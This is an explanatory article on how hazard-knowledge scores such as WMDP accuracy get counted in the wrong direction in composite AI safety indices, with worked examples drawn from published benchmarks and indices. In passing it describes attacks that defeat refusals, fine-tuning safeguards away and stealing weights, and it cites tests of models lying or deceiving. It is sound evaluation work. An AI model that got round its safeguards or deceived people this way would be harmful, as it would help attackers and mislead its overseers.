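# Sign errors when hazard-knowledge scores enter composite safety indices

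## Hazard-knowledge tests and how a composite index is built

A composite safety index gives each AI model a single number for its safety. It combines results from several tests, usually as a weighted average. Most of the tests measure something a safer model does better, such as refusing to help with a crime. A few measure how much a large language model (LLM) knows about making weapons or breaking into computers, and a higher score on these may mean more danger. The index contains a sign error if it counts such a score in the opposite direction from the one its stated purpose requires.

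Suppose a model correctly answers 85% of the questions on a weapons-knowledge test and refuses 90% of the harmful requests in another test. If the people building a composite index average the two scores as they stand, the result is (0.85 + 0.90) / 2 = 0.875, which makes the model look fairly safe. If they instead count weapons knowledge against the model and replace 0.85 with 1 − 0.85 = 0.15, the same model scores 0.525.

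A score of 85% is ordinary on the biology questions of one widely used test. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) reports scores from 78.1% to 86.4% for four models, and *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2026) reports about 82% for Amazon's model.

### What the knowledge tests measure

Those figures come from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a test of 3,668 multiple-choice questions introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024). It has 1,273 questions on biology, 408 on chemistry and 1,987 on cybersecurity. Each question has four options, so a model that guesses will get about 25% right. The share of correct answers is a hazard-knowledge score because the answers could help someone cause mass harm.

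WMDP is called a "proxy" because its questions cover topics that lead up to dangerous knowledge, border on it or form one component of it. A public test made of real weapons instructions would itself help attackers. The questions were developed from threat models, which describe how an attacker might use an LLM at each stage of an attack. At least two experts from different organizations checked each question, and anything that reviewers judged sensitive was removed. Of the removed biology questions, 122 were kept as a private test, and Zephyr-7B, a small open model, scored about as well on these as on the public questions. The WMDP paper presents this as a sign that the benchmark is a reasonable stand-in for the more dangerous material. The check is fairly weak, since it covers one model and one subject.

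Li and colleagues give two uses for WMDP. The first is to estimate how much hazardous knowledge a model has. They say a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge a malicious user would need, but one with a high score is "not necessarily unsafe", because it may be unable to put the pieces together in the right order to make a weapon. The second use is to test unlearning, which is training that removes knowledge from a model. An unlearning method does well if WMDP accuracy falls while general ability stays the same.

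The authors supplied such a method themselves, called RMU. It fine-tunes the model to minimize a sum of two terms:

L = L_forget + α · L_retain

The forget term applies to text about hazardous topics. It pushes the model's activations (the numbers one layer passes to the next) toward a fixed random direction and makes them unusually large, so that they are of little use to later layers. The retain term applies to ordinary encyclopedia text and penalizes any change from the original model's activations. The constant α sets the balance between the two terms.

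In 2024 the method took accuracy on biology and cybersecurity close to chance on three open models. It left scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, almost intact:

| Model | WMDP biology, before → after (%) | WMDP cybersecurity, before → after (%) | MMLU, before → after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 |
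| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 |

The knowledge also seemed hard to recover. Simple classifiers trained on the altered models' internal activations found the right answers only slightly more often than chance. An automated attack that searches for a prompt to defeat a model's refusals extracted answers from the original Yi-34B in fewer than 50 steps, but it got only gibberish from the altered version after 2,500. The attack was tested on just two prompts.

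The MMLU average hides a large drop in the two subjects closest to the removed material, introductory virology and computer security. The study did not try to remove chemistry knowledge, because it was unclear whether the benefit would outweigh the damage to general ability. It also does not deal with people who download an open model and train the knowledge back in. The 2024 figures are no longer the best available. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) reports a method, UUE, that gets lower WMDP accuracy than RMU on both of the small models the paper covers, with slightly higher MMLU scores.

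How testers collect answers also affects what the score means. Li and colleagues compare the probabilities that the model assigns to the letters A, B, C and D and take the highest as its answer. A model trained to refuse cannot do so under this method, so the score reflects knowledge alone. Other testers have the model write out its answer, as does Inspect Evals' *WMDP*, a version of the test in a public collection of evaluation software, which then computes simple accuracy. A written refusal contains no correct letter, so a model that knows the material but declines to discuss it can get a low score. This effect was small in one comparison. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* found that OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b refused 0.6% of the biology questions and 1.7% of the chemistry questions, and that the other models refused none.

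The Virology Capabilities Test applies the same idea to laboratory practice. Its 322 questions, many of them based on images, cover troubleshooting virology experiments when a web search will not give the answer. According to the Center for AI Safety's *An Expert Virology Benchmark*, OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8% on the test in 2025, while human experts averaged 22.1%.

### Protective scores

Most safety tests measure how a model responds to harmful requests. The simplest measure is the refusal rate, the share of harmful requests that the model declines. A higher refusal rate means more resistance to misuse, so it is a protective score, and an index can include it without reversing its sign.

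A refusal rate on plainly worded requests can flatter a model, because people who want harmful help often disguise what they ask for. Testers therefore attack the model on purpose, a practice known as red teaming, and report the attack success rate (ASR). Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, define it as the percentage of test prompts that get the model to produce a given harmful behavior. For N test prompts x₁ to x_N aimed at behavior y,

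ASR = (1/N) · Σ c(f(x_i), y)

where f(x_i) is the model's reply to prompt x_i, and c is a classifier that returns 1 if the reply carries out the behavior and 0 if it does not. *HarmBench* contains 510 such behaviors, and its first round of results covers 18 attack methods and 33 models and defenses.

A lower attack success rate (ASR) is better, so an index has to invert it before adding it to a refusal rate. A model with an ASR of 12% gets a protective score of 1 − 0.12 = 0.88. Few people would object to this inversion, since a successful attack is a failure under any ordinary understanding of safety.

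The classifier returns 0 for any reply that fails to carry out the behavior, even if the model failed because it did not know how, so 1 − ASR is not a refusal rate. A weak model with no refusal training might get a fairly good protective score on chemical weapons requests simply because it lacks the knowledge. ASR also depends on how long a reply the tester allows. Mazeika and colleagues found that this length can shift ASR by up to 30%, which made results from earlier papers nearly impossible to compare. They fixed the length at 512 tokens, the word fragments in which LLMs produce text.

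### From test results to one number

Statisticians developed methods for building composite indices mostly to rank countries, long before anyone wanted to rank AI models. The European Commission's *Your 10-Step Pocket Guide to Composite Indicators & Scoreboards* covers the whole process, from defining the concept to drawing the charts. The arithmetic consists of four operations, which are orienting each metric, rescaling it, weighting it, and aggregating the results. The guide puts the first two under one heading, and the OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008) groups weighting with aggregation. Keeping all four separate helps here because the sign error occurs in only one of them.

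To orient the metrics, the builder decides whether higher or lower is better for each one and reverses those where lower is better. The European Commission says that after this adjustment, a higher score should mean better performance on the concept being measured. For a score x between 0 and 1, the oriented score s is x if higher is better and 1 − x if lower is better. Test results do not always state which direction is better. Li and colleagues, whose paper is about removing knowledge, print a downward arrow beside WMDP in their results table, whereas Inspect Evals describes the output only as accuracy. Someone who copies accuracies into a spreadsheet of safety metrics has to supply the direction, and the word "accuracy" suggests that higher is better, which is wrong if the index is supposed to reward an absence of hazardous knowledge.

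Metrics with different units or ranges must be rescaled to a common scale. A popular method is min-max scaling, which subtracts the lowest value in the group from each score and divides by the range. This can greatly magnify small differences. The four biology scores in *Code World Model Preparedness Report* lie within 8.3 points of one another, with margins of error of about two points each way. Min-max scaling would put the lowest at 0 and the highest at 1, and if the metric's orientation is wrong, the full magnified difference would count in the wrong direction.

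A model that has no hazardous knowledge and guesses on WMDP, a multiple-choice test, will score 0.25, so its inverted score is 0.75, while a perfect refusal rate is 1. A builder can correct for this by rescaling the WMDP score before inverting it, so that chance is 0 and a perfect score is 1. The 85% in the opening example then becomes (0.85 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.80, which inverts to 0.20.

Rescaling also assumes that every model took the same test, which may not be true. *The WMDP Benchmark*, the Center for AI Safety's launch announcement, reports 4,157 questions. According to the project's notes, copied on Ecosyste.ms, in April 2024 the team removed some cybersecurity questions because of their length and some biology questions because they had too little potential for misuse. The virology test has a similar problem. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports 279 questions in the full set,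 compared with the Center for AI Safety's 322, and gives results only for the 107 that do not require images.

The builder assigns each metric a weight, which is its share of the total. Equal weights are common and look neutral, but the data can also introduce weights that the builder doesn't notice. If an index uses one accuracy figure over all WMDP questions, cybersecurity makes up 54% of that figure and chemistry 11%, because those are their shares of the questions.

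**Aggregate.** The usual choice is the weighted average,

I = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

where s₁ to sₙ are the oriented and rescaled scores and the weights w₁ to wₙ add up to 1. This is a compensatory average, which means that a good score on one metric can make up for a bad score on another. In the opening example, with the knowledge score inverted, a 0.90 for refusals lifts a 0.15 for knowledge to an overall 0.525. A geometric mean, which multiplies the scores and takes a root, is less forgiving and gives about 0.37. But a stricter formula does nothing for a metric that went in the wrong way round. The geometric mean of 0.85 and 0.90 is about 0.875, the same as the plain average to three decimal places.

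So a sign error arises in the first operation and passes through the other three. They accept any number between 0 and 1, including one that should have been subtracted from 1. Every value stays within its range and the weights still add up to 1, so the software has no fault to report.

A reader can't detect a sign error from the composite score alone. Suppose two indices each average a knowledge score and a refusal score, and both report 0.875. The first uses the knowledge score without inverting it, for a model that answers 85% of the weapons questions correctly and refuses 90% of harmful requests, which gives (0.85 + 0.90) / 2 = 0.875. The second inverts the knowledge score, for a model that answers 25% correctly, no better than guessing, and refuses every harmful request, which gives (0.75 + 1.00) / 2 = 0.875. To tell the two cases apart, a reader needs the separate scores and the direction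 in which each index counts them.

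## What decides the right sign

Statisticians who build country indices call the direction of a metric its polarity. Mazziotta (2024), in *The perfect composite index does not exist*, defines it as the sign of the relationship between an indicator and the phenomenon being measured. The same gross domestic product (GDP) figures have positive polarity in an index of development and negative polarity in an index of poverty, because the two indices are meant to measure different things.

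The same happens with safety tests for AI models. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, ran eight safety benchmarks on up to 192 models and scored each reply 1 if it was the one the benchmark rewards. One benchmark, OR-Bench-Hard, consists of harmless requests that look harmful, so a model earns a 1 by answering. Models that did well at refusing harmful requests tended to do badly on it, with correlations between −0.67 and −0.77 for two of the refusal benchmarks. A high OR-Bench-Hard score would therefore have to lower an index of strictness but raise an index of good judgment about requests.

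The right sign for a hazard-knowledge score depends on the construct, which is the property the index is meant to measure, so the test alone isn't enough to determine the sign.

### A definition of the sign error

Let h be a model's hazard-knowledge score, I the index, and C the construct that the builder has declared. The index contains a sign error if a rise in h moves I one way and C the other way, while everything else about the model stays the same. In the notation of calculus,

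(∂I/∂h) · (∂C/∂h) < 0

The left factor comes directly from the formula. In a weighted average, it is the metric's weight, w, if the builder adds the score as it stands, and −w if the builder inverts it. The right factor is harder to determine because it requires an argument about how knowledge affects the construct.

Holding everything else the same means comparing a model with a more knowledgeable copy of it that has the same refusal training, filters and access rules. Real models that differ in knowledge usually differ in other ways too, but the definition ignores those differences. If the construct doesn't depend on h, the right factor is zero, so the score doesn't belong in the index, though including it isn't a sign error.

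If an index doesn't state what it measures, no one can show that it has a sign error, because the right sign is undefined. Suppose a website publishes an "AI safety score" without explaining what it means by safety. A critic can say that the score has the wrong sign if it is about danger from misuse, but its publisher can answer that it was meant to measure something else.

Benchmarks often don't clearly define what they measure. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) finds that the safety construct "remains under-specified" in the benchmarks it reviews. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) describes a review of 445 articles on AI benchmarks in general, many of which used contested or unclear definitions of what they were measuring. There may also be no single property to define. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) points out that a benchmark can only measure a construct that exists,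 and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that their eight benchmarks could not be reduced to one safety ability.

A builder's other choices give some clues: someone who inverts the attack success rate (ASR) evidently thinks misuse is bad, but may want the index to measure danger either before or after safeguards. Whether the sign is wrong depends on which of these the builder meant. Leaving this undefined is itself a fault, and the OECD handbook puts it first among the things to fix: "What is badly defined is likely to be badly measured".

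### Faults that resemble a sign error

Take again the model that answers 85% of the weapons questions correctly and refuses 90% of harmful requests, and suppose that the construct calls for inversion. The builder averages the two scores with equal weights. Five ways of treating the knowledge score give these results:

| Treatment of the knowledge score | Value entered | Index | If accuracy rises, the index |
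|---|---|---|---|
| Invert once | 0.15 | 0.525 | falls |
| Correct for guessing, then invert | 0.20 | 0.550 | falls |
| Add as it stands | 0.85 | 0.875 | rises |
| Invert twice | 0.85 | 0.875 | rises |
| Leave out | none | 0.900 | stays the same |

Double inversion has the same effect as no inversion, so it is also a sign error, but it has a different cause and needs a different repair. It can happen when a builder imports scores that someone else has already inverted. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), which studied whether safety benchmarks merely track general ability, redefined every metric so that a higher score meant more safety, and higher accuracy on WMDP therefore gives a lower score in its data. That is consistent with the paper's purpose, but a builder who imports the column and remembers only that lower is better on WMDP will invert it again.

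Software makes it easy to invert a score twice. Vidoli's normalization function for the statistical language R relies on the user to label each metric POS or NEG. For a NEG metric, it rescales and inverts the values by computing (max − x) / (max − min). Suppose three models have WMDP accuracies of 0.25, 0.55 and 0.85, but the user imports them already inverted, as 0.75, 0.45 and 0.15. With the label NEG, the function returns 0, 0.5 and 1, so the model with the most hazardous knowledge gets the top safety score. The imported column needed the label POS, even though NEG is correct for raw WMDP accuracy.

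Leaving the metric out gives it a weight of zero. If the construct depends on hazardous knowledge, the index is then incomplete, but it doesn't move in the wrong direction. Omission is sometimes correct, as when another metric already measures the same thing.

A scaling error distorts the gaps between models but leaves the direction right, so a model that learns more hazardous facts still loses points. Mazziotta lists two ways to reverse a metric. Subtracting each score from the maximum preserves the gaps, while taking the reciprocal changes them. For evenly spaced accuracies of 0.25, 0.55 and 0.85, the reciprocals are 4.00, 1.82 and 1.18, so the first gap is more than three times the second. This could change the order of models in the composite, because differences in the knowledge score count more at low accuracies than at high ones.

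A builder can tell these faults apart by raising one model's raw accuracy, keeping its other inputs fixed, and recomputing the index. With min-max scaling, the model should not have the highest or lowest accuracy in the group, or the change will also shift the scale for the others.

### Four constructs and their signs

The simplest case is a safety index whose construct is danger if all safeguards fail. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, call a model without its safeguards "pre-mitigation" and list several ways for attackers to get at it: writing prompts that defeat refusal training, using a company's own fine-tuning service to train the refusals away, or stealing the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. If the company has published the weights, attackers can download them. In all these cases,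 a model with more hazardous knowledge can give attackers more help, so the index has to count that knowledge against the model. Refusal rates don't belong in the index, because its construct assumes that refusals have failed. The model in the table would therefore score 0.15 however many requests it refuses.

When an index measures danger to the public from a model offered behind safeguards, ordinary users get only what the safeguards let through, so hazard knowledge counts against the model only to the extent that the safeguards fail. If they block all hazardous information, extra knowledge doesn't change the danger.

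Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, give an example with four commercial models. They used accuracy on the WMDP chemistry questions as a measure of knowledge, then rewrote the questions as requests that someone building a chemical weapon might make and counted how often each model complied:

| Model | WMDP chemistry accuracy | Compliance with dangerous requests |
|---|---|---|
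| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | below 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | below 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | below 15% |

GPT-4o and o1 know about the same amount of chemistry, so inverting the score lowers their indices by about the same number of points. Yet a member of the public could get far more dangerous help from GPT-4o. Bowen and colleagues present this as a demonstration, not a formal safety evaluation, and these models are now old, but the example shows why a fixed penalty for knowledge fits this construct poorly. The sign is negative, but the size of the penalty should vary with leakage, which is an argument for multiplying knowledge by leakage instead of adding them.

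The sign reverses when an index measures usefulness to vetted researchers. Li and colleagues propose that companies serve everyday users a version of the model with the hazardous knowledge removed and keep the full model for approved users, such as security professionals and virology researchers. They warn that removing cybersecurity knowledge in particular may hurt defenders as much as attackers. An index that ranks models for approved users should therefore add the hazard-knowledge score without inverting it. WMDP is an imperfect test for this purpose. It covers mostly offensive knowledge, to keep unlearning from removing things like biosafety protocols, so a high score is only indirect evidence that a model would help a defender.

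The last construct is the success of an unlearning method on one fixed base model. Unlearning is meant to remove hazardous knowledge, so the hazard-knowledge score after training gets a negative sign. But a method can also lower that score mostly by damaging the model's general ability. In one version of the WMDP paper, a method called LLMU lowered Zephyr-7B's biology accuracy by 6 points, but it also lowered its MMLU accuracy by 13 points and its score on a conversation test from 7.33 to 1.00. The index therefore needs general ability as a second metric, with a positive sign.

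### The argument for inversion

Most people who want to invert hazard-knowledge scores have something like this in mind:

1. People who want to cause mass harm need knowledge that a model can give them.
2. The hazard-knowledge test measures that knowledge.
3. The index ranks models by how dangerous they are.
4. No other metric in the index already counts the knowledge.

Therefore, the index should count the score against the model. Each premise is open to an objection, and the objections don't all have the same consequence.

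Much of the knowledge needed for misuse may be available without the model. Li and colleagues say that some of the biology in WMDP is mainly material that an unskilled person could easily find online. A would-be attacker also needs materials, equipment and practical skill. If the model adds nothing to what a search engine provides, its knowledge creates no extra danger.

A model can save an attacker time even when the facts are public, for example by finding and explaining the relevant ones. Li and colleagues argue from threat models that this matters, but the size of the effect is uncertain. Even a small contribution to danger gives the score a negative sign, and the builder can respond to doubt by lowering the weight. If the contribution were zero, the builder should leave the score out rather than give it a positive sign.

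**The test measures hazard knowledge.** Answering multiple-choice questions is very different from helping someone build a weapon, as the WMDP paper acknowledges. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* describes a general form of this problem, in which a benchmark stands in for an abstract idea of safety and a score then stands in for the benchmark.

The private biology questions provide some evidence that the proxy works. In one version of the paper, Li and colleagues also used them to test two models after unlearning. Accuracy was again similar on the private and public questions, so removing the public knowledge also removed the more sensitive kind. But the private questions still test knowledge, not the ability to carry out a plan. Low scores are more informative, because a model that doesn't know the basics probably can't help much. A difference between 30% and 80% is therefore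 good grounds for a penalty, while one between 82% and 86% may mean very little for actual danger.

I think most disputes about the sign are really about whether the index ranks models by danger, whatever the parties say about the test. An index might instead rank them by how well their companies have trained them to behave, or by how useful they are to approved researchers.

Inverting a hazard-knowledge score is justified only if the index measures danger. A defender of inversion can therefore fairly ask the builder to write down which construct the index measures. If the answer is danger, the builder also has to say whether that means the danger before safeguards or the danger that remains after them.

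The right sign depends partly on whether another metric in the index already gives credit for ignorance of hazards. Ignorance lowers the attack success rate (ASR) just as refusals do, so an index that includes 1 − ASR already gives some credit for it. Inverting a WMDP score gives that credit again. Bowen and colleagues name both WMDP and HarmBench as indicators of harmful capabilities.

The OECD handbook discusses a similar overlap in innovation indices, which often mix research spending, an input, with the number of new products, an output. It recommends using only the outputs if the index is about innovation performance. By analogy, hazardous knowledge is an input to misuse and a successful attack is an output. A builder who wants to rank guarded services and has a thorough red-teaming result has a good case for leaving out the knowledge score.

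The case is weaker if the index measures danger when safeguards fail. An attack success rate (ASR) covers only the attacks that testers tried, and a new attack or theft of the model's weights may expose knowledge that those attacks did not. The two metrics then overlap only partly, so the builder can keep both and count one of them less.

So the argument for a penalty holds when the index measures danger if all safeguards fail, provided that the test is a reasonable proxy. When the index measures danger through a guarded service, the argument supports a penalty that depends on leakage, or no separate penalty if the attack success rate (ASR) already accounts for leakage. Doubts about the test and about the value of public knowledge mostly affect how large the penalty should be.

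### Three imagined models

Three extreme cases make the differences easier to see. The random model answers at random, so it gets 25% on WMDP and can't carry out any harmful request. The guarded expert gets 90%, runs only on its developer's servers, and never leaks anything. The published expert is the same model with the same refusal training, but anyone can download its weights and train the refusals away.

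The three constructs that apply to finished models put them in different orders:

| Construct | Best | Worst |
|---|---|---|
| Safety if all safeguards fail | Random model | Both experts, tied |
| Safety of the public, given actual access | Random model and guarded expert, tied | Published expert |
| Usefulness to vetted researchers | Both experts, roughly tied | Random model |

Now suppose a builder averages the knowledge score with 1 − ASR and tests all three models as their developers released them. No attack succeeds, so each model gets a protective score of 1. With inversion, the random model scores (0.75 + 1) / 2 = 0.875 and both experts score (0.10 + 1) / 2 = 0.55. Without inversion, the random model scores 0.625 and both experts score 0.95.

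Neither version of the index separates the two experts, because they are the same model and differ only in who has the weights, which no question put to the model can reveal. To account for the public's actual exposure, a builder has to include access as a separate input or test the published model after an attacker has fine-tuned it. If fine-tuning raises its ASR to 100%, its inverted index falls from 0.55 to 0.05.

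Bowen and colleagues treat these cases in much the same way. They think a model with dangerous capabilities and strong refusals may be suitable for a restricted service, but that its developer shouldn't give outsiders direct access to the weights. For a model with no dangerous capabilities and weak refusals, they say deployment may still be safe, but warn that a more capable successor will need better safeguards.

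An index that measures how dangerous models would be if all safeguards failed should rank the random model as safest, because that model contains nothing worth stealing. The result looks absurd because people take "safest" to describe a model they would want to use or a developer that has done careful work. The random model is useless, and its developer may have done no safety work. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* warns that a model "might appear safe only because it has low pre-mitigation capabilities", which leaves open whether the safeguards would hold in a stronger version.

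The same ranking is wrong as a measure of public danger because the guarded expert poses no more risk than the random model. With zero leakage, extra knowledge doesn't affect public safety, so the index penalizes something that makes no difference, which isn't strictly a sign error. Adding the score without inverting it would be worse, because any leakage would make that a true sign error.

An index may also cover accidents, in which case the random model should lose points on other tests. A hospital that relied on it could put patients at risk. Ren and colleagues note that more capable systems are less likely to cause random accidents but could do more harm in the wrong hands. The risk of accidents is a reason to include a reliability test with a positive sign, but it doesn't change the sign of hazardous knowledge.

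### Versions of one model and different models

Inversion is easier to defend when every entry is a version of the same base model. Suppose a researcher applies three unlearning methods to one model and ranks the results. All three versions started with the same training data, size and refusal training, and the researcher can check general ability before and after. Other things are nearly equal, so a lower WMDP score is good evidence that a method removed hazardous knowledge.

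A comparison between different models has no such control. In the chemistry comparison above, inversion would give Gemini 1.5 Pro a score of 0.55 and o1 a score between 0.25 and 0.30. This may reflect a real difference in how much each model could help an attacker if it had no safeguards. But it doesn't show that Google did anything to make its model safer, so the index isn't a reliable measure of safety work. A model that is weaker at chemistry in general would also score higher.

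Ren and colleagues describe a similar problem with the Brier score, which compares a model's stated confidence with whether its answers are right. It is the sum of two terms. One is calibration error, which is large if a model is 90% confident in answers that are right only 60% of the time. The other shrinks as the model becomes highly accurate. When researchers compare calibration techniques on a single model, accuracy may stay about the same, and changes in the Brier score then mostly reflect calibration. Across different language models, the Brier results had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, compared with 20.1% for a metric that contains only the calibration term. Ren and colleagues conclude that the Brier score can work well for comparisons within one model but be highly misleading when used to compare different models.

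An inverted WMDP score can mislead in the same way if the index is supposed to show the effect of safety work. It is still sensible for ranking different models by how dangerous they would be without safeguards, because the reason a model lacks the knowledge doesn't matter for that ranking. "Versions of one model" also has to mean versions of the same base model, because a company's next release may keep the name but be a newly trained system with more knowledge and different safeguards.

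Researchers could agree to use the inverted score only when they hold the model constant, but Ren and colleagues doubt that such norms last. They say that early research on robustness to corrupted images used metrics that controlled for general ability, but later work moved away from them. A WMDP result from an unlearning paper could easily end up in a table of unrelated models, with its downward arrow but without the explanation for it.

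## How published indices and leaderboards count hazard knowledge

Most published safety indices contain no hazard-knowledge score, so their builders don't have to choose its sign. These indices measure how models behave, mainly by checking their replies to harmful requests. Hazard-knowledge scores are more common in indices of biological capability, where a higher score is meant to raise the index, and on websites that rank models on one test at a time.

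The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine AI companies. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks, gave its reviewers results from four safety indices: HELM Safety, AIR-Bench, TrustLLM and the Center for AI Safety's Risk Index. The results date from May 2026, so the newest models are missing.

### Indices that leave knowledge out

Stanford University's HELM Safety measures how reliably models avoid harmful output. Three of its five parts, HarmBench, SimpleSafetyTests and AnthropicRedTeam, consist of harmful requests or hostile prompts. XSTest checks whether a model refuses dangerous requests while still answering harmless ones, and BBQ tests for social bias. Each part is scored from 0 to 1, with 1 the safest, and the overall score is their unweighted average.

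HarmBench comes closest to weapons knowledge, because some of its requests concern chemical and biological harm. HELM Safety gives the model 400 of the requests that Mazeika and colleagues collected, without the disguises an attacker might use. A safe reply earns credit whether or not the model knows how to do what the user wants.

The institute's table gives Gemini 3.1 Pro an average of 0.87, but its five scores average 0.70. The 0.87 is the average without its score of 0.00 on BBQ. Guessing would earn far more than zero on a multiple-choice test, so the scoring software probably failed to parse the model's answers, and there may have been a good reason to drop the result. But someone who sees only the 0.87 can't tell that it covers four tests while the other models' averages cover five.

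AIR-Bench contains 5,694 tests in 314 risk categories drawn from government regulations and company policies. A model's score is the share of requests it appropriately refuses. GLM 5.1, from the Chinese company Z.ai, had the top score of 0.94. Z.ai publishes the weights of its frontier model, and the Future of Life Institute lists no tamper-resistant safeguards on them. The 0.94 score applies to the model as Z.ai released it. How much a fine-tuned copy could help an attacker depends partly on what the model knows, which AIR-Bench doesn't measure.

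TrustLLM averages six dimensions: truthfulness, safety, fairness, robustness, privacy and machine ethics. It came out in January 2024, two months before WMDP, so the original version can't have included WMDP. The same is true of DecodingTrust, a trustworthiness suite from 2023. TrustLLM rewards knowledge in general, because a model that knows more facts will usually make fewer false statements and so score higher on truthfulness. If someone later added WMDP to a suite like this and grouped it with the tests of factual accuracy, it would count in the wrong direction for any index of danger from misuse.

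Model developers also compute their own safety averages. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on a family of open models, defines its final safety score as the average, over several benchmarks, of how often the model correctly refuses or complies. On HarmBench the model should refuse, while XSTest also includes harmless requests that it should answer. A higher score is therefore better on every benchmark that enters the average. WMDP accuracy doesn't fit this scheme because it measures whether answers are factually correct, which leaves open whether the model should have the knowledge.

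BenchLM, a website that ranks models, takes a middle course. It displays WMDP results but keeps them out of its overall ranking.

Leaving out hazard knowledge suits an index of behavior, but it becomes a gap when people use the index to judge how dangerous a model would be without its safeguards. A model's HELM Safety score could stay at 0.97 from one release to the next while its knowledge of virology doubled.

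### The Center for AI Safety's Risk Index

The Center for AI Safety launched its Risk Index in late 2025 as part of a public dashboard. The center's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* describes the index as an average of six tests for "high-risk behaviors", on a scale from 0 to 100 where lower is safer. At launch, Claude Opus 4.5 had the safest score, 33.6. Gemini 3 Pro ranked first on the dashboard's separate text and vision capability rankings but ninth on risk.

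Because a higher index score means more risk, an attack success rate can be added as it stands and a refusal rate has to be inverted, which is the reverse of the rule for a safety score. If the Center for AI Safety added WMDP accuracy to measure danger when safeguards fail, inverting it would be a sign error.

The Future of Life Institute copied the index on May 15, 2026. These are the scores for three of the eight models with results:

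| Test | What a high score means | Claude Opus 4.7 | Grok 4.3 | Mistral Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Red Teaming | Attacks on the model often succeed | 44.5 | 90.1 | 90.9 |
| Virology Capabilities Test, refusal set | See below | 42.3 | 43.9 | 100.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, miscalibration | Stated confidence is far from actual accuracy | 28.1 | 42.5 | 80.5 |
| MASK | The model lies under pressure | 17.1 | 48.3 | 58.6 |
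| Machiavelli | The model deceives others in text games | 56.0 | 53.7 | 66.1 |
| TextQuests Harm | The model does wanton harm in adventure games | 20.8 | 3.9 | 19.5 |
| **Average** | More risk | 34.8 | 47.1 | 69.3 |

The virology row uses only those questions from the Virology Capabilities Test that experts think a model should refuse because the answers could help with misuse. The institute describes the score as the rate at which models refuse these questions. If that were literally true, Mistral Large would have refused all of them, and the index would count this as the worst possible result.

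The Center for AI Safety, however, describes the refusal set as measuring a model's "usefulness at answering dual-use biology questions", so a high number should mean that the model answered. The number is very unlikely to be the share of correct answers, because Mistral Large's score is 100, while human experts averaged only about 22% on the full test. The row most likely gives the share of hazardous questions that the model didn't refuse. If so, the row's direction is right and only its description is wrong.

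A reader who trusted the wording would wrongly subtract each value in the row from 100. Claude Opus 4.7 would then average 37.4 and lose first place to GPT-5.5, whose average would fall from 42.3 to 31.0.

If the row counts answers without checking whether they are right, the Risk Index contains no hazard-knowledge score, despite the word "virology". A model that answers every question with nonsense would get the same 100 as one that gives expert advice. This scoring suits a measure of risky behavior, since a model that tries to answer has failed to refuse, but it suits an index of actual danger less well.

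The risk score in FORTRESS, a test from Scale Labs, takes the quality of the help into account. For each harmful prompt, experts wrote four to seven yes-or-no questions about whether the reply contains information that someone could act on. Three language models judge the reply, and its harm score is the percentage of questions to which at least two of them answer yes. If a prompt has five questions, a vague reply that gets a yes on one scores 20%, while a complete set of instructions scores 100%. As with an attack success rate, a model can score lower either because it refuses or because it lacks the knowledge to help.

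The Risk Index is also a compensatory average. Grok 4.3 scored a very poor 90.1 on Agent Red Teaming but still came third of the eight models because it had the lowest score on TextQuests Harm and nearly the lowest on the virology questions. Alibaba's Qwen3.6 Max has no red-teaming result, so its 56.3 is an average of five tests. That puts it just ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro, which has 57.7. Any red-teaming score above 64.6 would put Qwen3.6 Max behind, and five of the seven models with red-teaming results scored higher.

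### Grades for testing

The Future of Life Institute's index measures how responsibly companies develop and deploy AI, using 37 indicators in six domains. Seven outside experts read the evidence and grade each company from A to F in the domains they know about. Within a domain, they can weight the indicators however they like. The institute averages the experts' grades within each domain and then averages the domain grades.

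One of the Future of Life Institute's indicators, on dangerous-capability evaluations, covers whether companies systematically test for dangerous capabilities before they release a model. A company therefore earns credit for running a test like WMDP and reporting how it did so. An earlier evidence sheet from the institute lists WMDP among the tests that Google DeepMind and xAI ran, without giving the scores.

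The 2026 grades fit this definition. OpenAI treats GPT-5.5 as having "High" capability in biology under its own safety framework, and Meta reports that its Muse Spark model meets a "high risk" threshold for chemical and biological threats before safeguards. In the risk-assessment domain, OpenAI got a C+ and Meta a D+. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral, for which the sheet lists no biological or chemical evaluations, each got an F. If high hazard scores had counted heavily against companies, OpenAI and Meta should have done worse. The comparison is only suggestive, because the domain grade also depends on five other indicators.

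Z.ai reported that its GLM-5 model scored 43.2% on CyberGym, a test of finding vulnerabilities in real software. Anthropic ran the same test as part of its safety evaluation of Claude Opus 4.7, and the institute lists it as part of that evaluation. The sheet also includes Z.ai's score, but with a note that it "is not related to risk assessment", apparently because Z.ai presented it as an ordinary benchmark result.

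An index of company practice should give developers credit for running the test, because it is useful to find out that a model is dangerous. But the grade is a poor measure of how dangerous the models are. Mistral would still get an F if its model contained less weapons knowledge than GPT-5.5.

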